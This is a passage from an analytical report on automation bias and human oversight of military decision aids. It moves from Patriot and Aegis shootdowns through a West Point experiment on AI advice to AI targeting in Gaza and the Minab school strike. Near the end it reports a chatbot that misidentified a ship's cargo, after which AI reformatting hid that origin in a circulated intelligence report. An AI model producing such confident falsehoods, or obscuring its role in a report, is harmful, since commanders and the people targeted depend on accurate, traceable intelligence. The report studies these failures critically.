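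Some of the British recommendations put no extra burden on the Patriot crew. The commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Either measure might have saved the Tornado, whose crew did not know that their IFF had failed and so had no reason to follow the existing procedures for aircraft without it.

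Two later publications also look beyond the operators. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Patriot shootdowns to flawed software development and acquisition. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a weapon. The Patriot case partly supports this. The Army could change its training and chain of command within a few years, but in 2017 Hawley still described the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing.

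### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and guides interceptors to them. Kahn and colleagues find its functions very similar to Patriot's.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Manual identification | Assigns an identity to each track |
| Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Receives an identity from the system |
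| Advice to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | In the loop: must order the launch |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | On the loop: can halt the engagement |

The Army favoured automatic engagement, while the Navy preferred to have people decide and assigned several qualified sailors to identifying a track. A 1991 Navy manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, sailors were to assume that the contact was an enemy. Teaching operators to doubt the equipment does not protect a friendly aircraft if they must treat it as hostile when they cannot resolve that doubt.

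The comparison shows that an organisation can choose how much authority to give a system, but it does not show which choice is safer. The two services had different missions and surroundings, and Kahn and colleagues compare a few notable accidents rather than accident rates. The manual dates from three years after the Navy's best-known Aegis accident, so it is weak evidence of what the crew had learned beforehand.

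### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the sensors detected, what the consoles showed and which buttons the operators pressed.

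The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The Airbus took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and the ship's system initially labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then detected a momentary IFF signal with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal did not come from the Airbus. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the interrogation equipment at the airfield and the equipment did not automatically follow a moving aircraft.

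The operator mistakenly announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system, where it had the standing of an official identification. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late.

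The captain had planned to engage at 20 miles but held his fire. About 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to shoot, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was still climbing, as it had been since take-off, and the petty officer's own console would have shown this. The captain's air-defence adviser had a similar readout but passed on the report without checking it. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he was using could not show altitude.

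Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one story rejects data that do not fit it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could test it afterwards. The petty officer made the reverse of a commission error, because he reported what he expected despite correct data. The adviser's error was closer to that of the simulator participants who did not look at their gauges, except that he relied on a person.

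Later summaries sometimes overstate how much Aegis got right. It correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that it also identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis detected a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight, but Iranian military aircraft could send codes of that type too. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry's report that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that the sensors gave no clear indication that this one was not an F-14. The crew therefore overrode correct altitude data, but not a correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

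Even the importance of the altitude error is uncertain. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was close, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height. His view deserves some caution because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first announced that the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor. He did recommend that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

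### From programmed rules to learned models

Many current AI systems learn to classify from training examples instead of following criteria written by people, but the same problems can affect them. Even if a learned model is very accurate in trials, a large share of its alarms can be false where real attacks are rare. An operator also gains little from checking the model's output against a signal it has already used, and can misunderstand the system's mode just as the tactical director did.

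Investigators will find some errors by learned models harder to explain. The RAF board could identify criteria that were too broad and recommend tighter ones, but engineers who test a learned model on many inputs and study its training data may find no single rule to correct. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists opacity among the risks of AI weapons, along with brittleness and vulnerability to deception.

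Learned models can also combine many weak clues and may classify ambiguous tracks better than fixed criteria do, so Patriot's mistakes do not show that a modern classifier would mistake a Tornado for a missile. But Hawley's advice to build trust through experience becomes harder to follow if developers retrain the model often, because an update can remove failures that a crew has learned to recognise and introduce others that they have never seen.

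## West Point cadets identifying aircraft with AI advice

The Patriot and Vincennes inquiries examined decisions that had already gone wrong, so they could not establish how often a trained person accepts a false label on an aircraft. Researchers can measure this by controlling when the advice is wrong, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot with Aegis.

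The researchers thought that officers who expect to fight at high speed might rely on software more than civilians do, or that their training might make them more careful with it.

### The task

Participants judged whether a pictured military aircraft was friendly or hostile by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. The first five rounds were practice, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten trials that followed, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and its features were harder to see. In the last five trials, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

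After giving a first answer, each participant read the opinion of a supposed team member and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants were told that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

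The advice was scripted rather than generated by an AI system, so better AI models since then do not make the experiment obsolete. But the advice was right in only half of the advice conditions, which is no better than guessing on a two-way choice, and real aids are right far more often. The participants had also recorded a judgment before seeing the advice, and people tend to agree with advice less when they have done so, as the radiology experiment in *Who Goes First?* found. A Patriot crew sees the software's label from the start, so it might accept wrong labels more readily than these participants accepted wrong advice.

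The cadets took the survey in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 participants from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. The 702 were those who had attended university and were no older than 25.

### What the error rates count

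The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier trials, where participants could see enough to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In a second analysis, which adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The second pair is about twice the first because it excludes trials in which the advice was right. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people doing five easier trials each should produce about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials with AI advice, which is close to the paper's denominator of 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the denominator is 516. Both denominators must therefore include trials with right advice as well as wrong, although nobody can make a commission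 error when the advice is right. The adjusted analysis used only trials with wrong advice. It included 870, somewhat fewer than the expected 1,050 or so, probably in large part because some participants did not answer all the questions about trust.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 | 20 |
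| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (assumed to be half) | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of trials with right advice (assumed to be half) | 90% | 89% |

The higher pair of figures is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often wrong advice will mislead someone. It still understates the danger, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets were probably right at first more often than the public, which gave them more chances to be misled, so their advantage over the public may be larger than the figures show.

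The last three rows of the table cast doubt on another of the paper's conclusions. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public showed similar algorithm aversion (44.4% and 45.1%), and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. But if half the trials had correct advice, these figures would mean that participants rejected it about 90% of the time. With only two possible answers, participants can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong, and it is hard to believe that cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right were wrong that often. The count must include people who were right at first, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer.

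The real rejection rates depend on how often the first answers were right, which the paper does not report. If first answers were as accurate as those in the practice rounds, the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they were offered and the public about a fifth. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only about 29 corrected answers among the cadets, and the practice rounds were easier than the trials. Still, the cadets may have been better at accepting good advice as well as resisting bad advice.

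### Tested and untested advisers

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was still being tested (4.6%). They switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). In the comparison group, neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a statistically significant effect. For both groups, the paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages.

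Kahn and colleagues interpret this as "justified confidence", meaning that the cadets matched their trust to the evidence. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one, and the cadets had only its description to judge it by. A supplier who exaggerated the system's testing might have persuaded them just as well.

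The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Members of the public who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, and its academic theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think this teaching, along with military training in high-stakes decisions, probably made the cadets more careful, though they accept they cannot prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is more definite than the evidence allows. The researchers did not test cadets before and after training or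 compare them with untrained cadets, so the difference could also come from the kind of people West Point admits.

The gap could also come from differences in skill or effort. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, even with unlimited time. Many of them may have misunderstood the task or not tried very hard. A person who is guessing loses little by following an adviser, especially one described as well tested, so some of the public's errors may not reflect bias. A clear gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but those scores are a crude measure of skill because they came from only five questions with two possible answers each.

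The same analysis gives some reason to doubt that knowing about AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (an average of 0.41, compared with 0.25), but once the analysis separated the two groups, this score did not predict who made errors. Other parts of the cadets' training, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, could still matter.

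Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on technology and that most people's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They concede that some of the cadets' higher scores reflect greater exposure to AI since 2022. A new public sample from 2025 would have settled this. The groups also differed in nationality and sex (28% of the cadets were women, against 57% of the public). The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited by their course director, and took part for a tiny amount of course credit.

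Skitka's 2000 experiment is better evidence that training can work, because she gave similar students different instructions, and those who learned about automation bias made fewer commission errors. The West Point experiment could not test for omission errors, because the adviser always offered an identification when participants had a chance to change their answers.

Training can also do harm, as when the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could likewise require personnel to trust an AI system more than they should, in which case individual caution would offer less protection.

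The cadets also didn't face the conditions in which operators make many of their mistakes. They had one task at a time, whereas the participants in the flight simulators had to divide their attention, and nobody would die if the cadets were wrong. The cadets were students, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The paper recommends similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

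### A little knowledge of AI

The full nine-country survey suggests that some knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The predicted chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

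Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, over-reliance among people with some background and better judgment among the most experienced. But their measure counts every change of answer, whether or not the advice was right, so a low rate of changes does not by itself show appropriate reliance. A separate result supports their interpretation more directly. Among people with low practice scores, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

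Few participants had high scores (three-quarters were below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1), so the estimate for the most experienced is less certain than the rise at lower scores. The survey also compared different people at one time rather than following them as they learned. If the curve does describe learning, a short introductory course could make soldiers more inclined to follow AI advice, and an army would need to teach them considerably more to get the benefit.

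Skill at the task seems to have made participants less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to self-confidence, but people who can recognise the aircraft also need advice less. The description of the adviser's testing mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI and made less difference to those with below-average trust, so publishing good test results may do little to win over sceptical operators.

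### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, has studied officers' stated attitudes toward AI instead of their decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports his October 2023 survey of senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. It was a conjoint survey, in which each person rates several hypothetical products whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how each feature affects the ratings. The officers rated their trust in AI technologies that the Army might use in a major war, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

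Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It was 0.47 for systems expected to cause the most civilian deaths. The officers also preferred systems under international regulation to unregulated ones, but it made no clear difference whether an adversary such as China used the same technology.

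Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the question to the officers concerned a technology that Army forces use in a war, and he argues, without demonstrating, that their attitudes carry over to strategic decisions. He and the philosopher Robert Sparrow conducted an earlier survey, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues cite their work as evidence that military personnel can trust AI in theory while holding conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

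The surveys are evidence against the assumption that soldiers will defer to any machine they are given, but they are weaker evidence of what soldiers will do when a machine gives them a recommendation. In the false engine fire experiment, the airline pilots acted less cautiously than their own questionnaire answers recommended.

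## AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in Gaza and Iran

Each West Point cadet judged one aircraft at a time with one adviser, whereas officers in a wartime headquarters work through hundreds of possible targets. The person who approves a strike usually sees a summary that other people and several software systems prepared. A targeting aid is a decision aid that gathers information about people, buildings and equipment, suggests which of them to attack, and may rank the suggestions or match them to weapons.

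The public knows less about these aids than about the Patriot missile system in 2003, because the armies that use them have published little about their mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the armies and companies involved dispute parts of it.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The software company Palantir makes the best-known American targeting aid, the Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to sort drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told the Carnegie Endowment that Colonel Drew Cukor then pushed for a digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, a much broader goal. The idea was controversial within his team.

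The current system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. A fixed site, such as a naval base, typically enters the process as an intelligence database record that gives its location and what analysts believe it is used for. Planners bring these records into Maven and use it to decide which sites fit the operation's aims. A site they propose for attack is called a nominated target.

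The nomination then passes through a series of reviews that the military calls the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts identify the site, and imagery specialists study pictures of it. Targeteers determine which weapon to use, where to aim it and what damage it will do. Lawyers assess whether the attack is lawful, and a commander approves or rejects it before a crew launches the weapon. Maven comes between the original intelligence and these reviews. Of the four stages of automation, it does much of the gathering and analysis and part of the choosing, while people stay in the loop for the decision to fire.

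Most of the reviewers do not start from the raw evidence, so their many checks are less independent than they appear. A lawyer can correctly judge that a naval base is a lawful target even if the building identified as one is actually a school.

The system's appeal is that it saves labor and time. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

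The comparison comes from exercises rather than a war, and it mainly concerns output. Some of the lost work was presumably copying information between systems, which software does better. But people who handle a file sometimes notice errors in it, and nobody has published a count of the errors the larger staff caught this way.

Speed also affects the total number of mistakes, even if each decision is as good as before. Let N be the number of proposed targets, e the share of them that are wrong, and q the chance that reviewers catch a wrong one. Then

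mistaken strikes = N·e·(1 − q)

If 2 records in 1,000 are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, 1,000 nominations lead to one mistaken strike. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of its 2026 war with Iran, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic. At the same rates, 13,000 nominations would lead to 13 mistaken strikes, or about 20 if haste meant reviewers caught only a quarter of the errors. These error rates are invented, but they show that an army that strikes many more targets needs better records or better checks to keep mistaken strikes from increasing.

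### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military used targeting aids on a large scale in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. One of them, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Guardian's *'The Gospel'* (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, 2023) quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in a day. The military described Gospel's output as a recommendation to an analyst, who was supposed to reach the same conclusion separately.

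Lavender is more controversial because it reportedly marks people. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who served during the war. In their account, the system scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

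If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate also came from one sample and may not apply to later versions of the list. The reported check would have removed few of the people listed by mistake. It would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who had the same name as a militant or used a militant's old phone. For men, the chance of correcting a wrong recommendation (q in the formula above) would be close to zero.

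The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

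The Guardian soon published evidence against the first part of this reply, the denial that the military uses AI to identify militants. *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024) reports on a recording of a February 2023 talk in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. The software started from known members and searched for people who resembled them. However, the officer was describing an earlier round of fighting, and he too said that people made the decisions.

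The dispute over the 20-second check is harder to settle, because officers under pressure may not have followed the rule requiring independent examination, and one officer's description of his own routine may not apply to every unit. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley et al., New York Times, 2024) supported the broader claim that the military used a largely unproven AI-based method to find new targets at great speed. It also reported that commanders had authorised officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. Some civilian deaths therefore resulted from a decision about acceptable harm and would have happened even if every name on the list had been correct.

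If Abraham's sources are right, "automation bias" describes the officers' behaviour only loosely. Their superiors knew roughly how often the system was wrong and approved its use anyway, so an officer who glanced at a name for 20 seconds was following policy. An army can have a serious oversight problem even if no one misjudges how reliable the software is.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that two missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and called the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century by number of child casualties. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who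 put the toll at 168 or more.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images from 2018 show a soccer pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. The main US intelligence database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

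An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the note never reached the record that planners used. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing a New York Times report, says the officials choosing targets had worked from seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear. That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because such images would date from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from above. The images may have been older than reported, or the officials may have seen a building without recognising it as a school.

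In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave high priority to the IRGC's navy. Someone entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

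Staff in earlier conflicts had spent hours preparing such lists, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. They also said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why the personnel expected this.

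CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises CNN's reporting that senior officers ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency". CNN's sources said this led directly to the strike. This account and Bloomberg's could both be true, since the commanders who set the pace were probably not the people who worked with the software.

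A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reached a harsher conclusion, finding that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target and that this failure was worse than negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the mission considered the strike an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, a legal question that does not depend on whether AI was involved. A White House spokeswoman replied that the Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

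| Source | Account of the strike | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg | Outdated intelligence, rushed planning, too much reliance on Maven and cuts to civilian-protection staff | The inquiry's report is secret, so outsiders cannot check their summary |
| UN fact-finding mission | The United States failed to verify the target, and there are reasonable grounds to conclude that it committed a war crime | "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply |
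| Palantir | The company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and no evidence shows that its software was at fault | The company has a commercial interest in this answer |
| Pentagon | The investigation continues, and the department has no findings to announce | The officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months |

The Pentagon does not appear to have released its report on the strike. Investigators gave their findings to Centcom in April 2026, according to CNN, but an official said that mistakes going back years needed further examination. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel the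 Pentagon to hand it over. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru reported that officials had still not said what caused the strike.

The secrecy also limits what the military can learn. CNN's sources said Centcom had restricted access to the investigators' interviews to a few officers, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used them. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally review all available intelligence after an important strike to establish what happened, but as of early July nobody had ordered that review.

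### Stale data and automation bias

The known error at Minab was in the data. No public evidence shows that Maven misread an image or that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also points out. Planners using a printed copy of the same database would have found the same label. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

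Calling Minab a case of automation bias therefore requires evidence that people relied on Maven's output instead of making a check they would otherwise have made. The best such evidence is the claim that staff expected Maven to flag stale data. If that claim is true, they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which is how omission errors happen.

Even so, Maven was apparently not required to find old classifications, so the staff relied on a check that did not exist. Their mistake was closer to the Patriot tactical director's confusion about the system's mode than to that of the students in the 1999 flight simulation, whose aid was supposed to announce events. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contracts say.

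Maven could compare the database with the 2019 remark only if someone had connected the system that held the remark, and a fused picture gives users little indication of what is missing. It was still reasonable to expect a system that combines 150 sources to detect when two of them disagree.

To measure Maven's effect, investigators would need to know how often planners corrected old records before they had Maven, who opened a recent image of the school before the strike, and what that person saw. The full inquiry may contain some of this information. If it shows that commanders knew the records were old and went ahead, the main failure was a deliberate decision to accept the risk, and better-designed software might not have changed that decision.

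Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to react to what looked like an incoming missile. Buildings do not move, and the United States chose when to start the war. If comparing a site's record with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, and staff could have done much of this before the order came. Some sites would have needed a longer look, but a short one can reveal features such as a wall and a soccer pitch beside a naval base.

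Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Deskilling through AI is unlikely to have caused this shortage, since it predates the current software. But an army that lacks experienced targeteers has a stronger reason to buy a system like Maven, and fewer people who can tell when its output looks wrong.

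Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This could be an improvement, because software can compare thousands of records without fatigue. But nobody has published how many faulty records the functions miss. Staff who wrongly believed that Maven checked for stale data may look at the records even less now that it does some of this checking.

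### The civilian-harm team that did not review the site

The US military had set up a separate check for this kind of error. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a misidentification in August 2021, the Biden administration built up a staff to prevent civilian deaths. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a strategy the Pentagon launched in 2022 that called for more thorough planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

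Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff across several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

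A civilian-harm team could have helped because its specialists look for civilians at or near a nominated target and for less dangerous ways to strike. Intelligence analysts look instead for signs that the target is what the record describes. At Minab, the team would have studied the area around the naval base without taking the IRGC label as its starting point, which would have given it some of the independence that the rest of the kill chain lacked.

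Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. Bloomberg reported, however, that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the Minab site. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days, so they would have had to choose which to examine. They might have prioritized a building that stood within 100 yards of a military base and had its own entrance and a playground, but only if someone had looked at a recent image.

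### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

At Minab, software passed on an error that people had made years earlier, but another incident in the same war began with an error by the AI system itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation published in September, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

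Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the most detailed account of the sequence. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst gave it to a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The distinction may matter little, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* repeats the official's remark.

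The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report repeated the claim about the cargo but no longer showed that it had come from a chatbot. Reports in this format look like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources, and commanders are used to relying on them. Before chatbots, analysts had to write these reports themselves, which gave at least one person a reason to go back through the evidence. Now an analyst can turn a weak claim into what looks like a finished assessment with almost no further thought.

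The mix of sources also made the claim harder to judge. Signals intelligence carries authority because few people have access to it, and a reader of the finished report could not easily tell whether the intercepted messages supported the conclusion about the cargo or only a related detail.

The analyst may have shown automation bias, but the public accounts leave this open. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. Unlike the cadets at West Point, who knew whether their adviser was an AI system, the officers who received the report did not know about the chatbot, so they could not have overrated it. They seem to have trusted a colleague's report, as the captain's adviser on the Vincennes did.

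Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the intelligence behind the report and discovered both the error and the use of the chatbot. None of the accounts explains what prompted them to look. If a rule required a second check before any boarding, the system worked, though very late. But an officer may simply have happened to have doubts, which would mean that luck played a large part in the outcome.

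The circumstances also made checking easier. A ship is slow, a boarding operation takes time to prepare, and a confrontation with China is alarming enough that officials ask for the evidence. A false report about a minor target might not get the same scrutiny. One source told CNN that AI systems had produced credible-sounding falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community, and errors in routine reports would be less likely to become public.

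The story relies on CNN's anonymous sources, and the many articles that repeat it add no independent confirmation. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, so the description of the report as "entirely false" is one source's judgement. Some retellings exaggerate the original claim, such as TechRadar's headline, which refers to nuclear arms on board rather than components for a weapons programme.

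Still, the conditions that produced the report are common. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models, and more than 1.3 million people soon used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service. According to TechRadar, they entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in 100,000 led to a false claim in a circulated report, ten million prompts would result in 100 such reports.

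Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts seemed more willing to trust the tools. The claim about younger analysts is an impression that nobody appears to have measured. Officials also said that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no common standard for verifying AI-generated information before an operation relies on it. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* quotes a source familiar with current policy as saying that, for targeting, there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

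## Rules and standards for military decision aids

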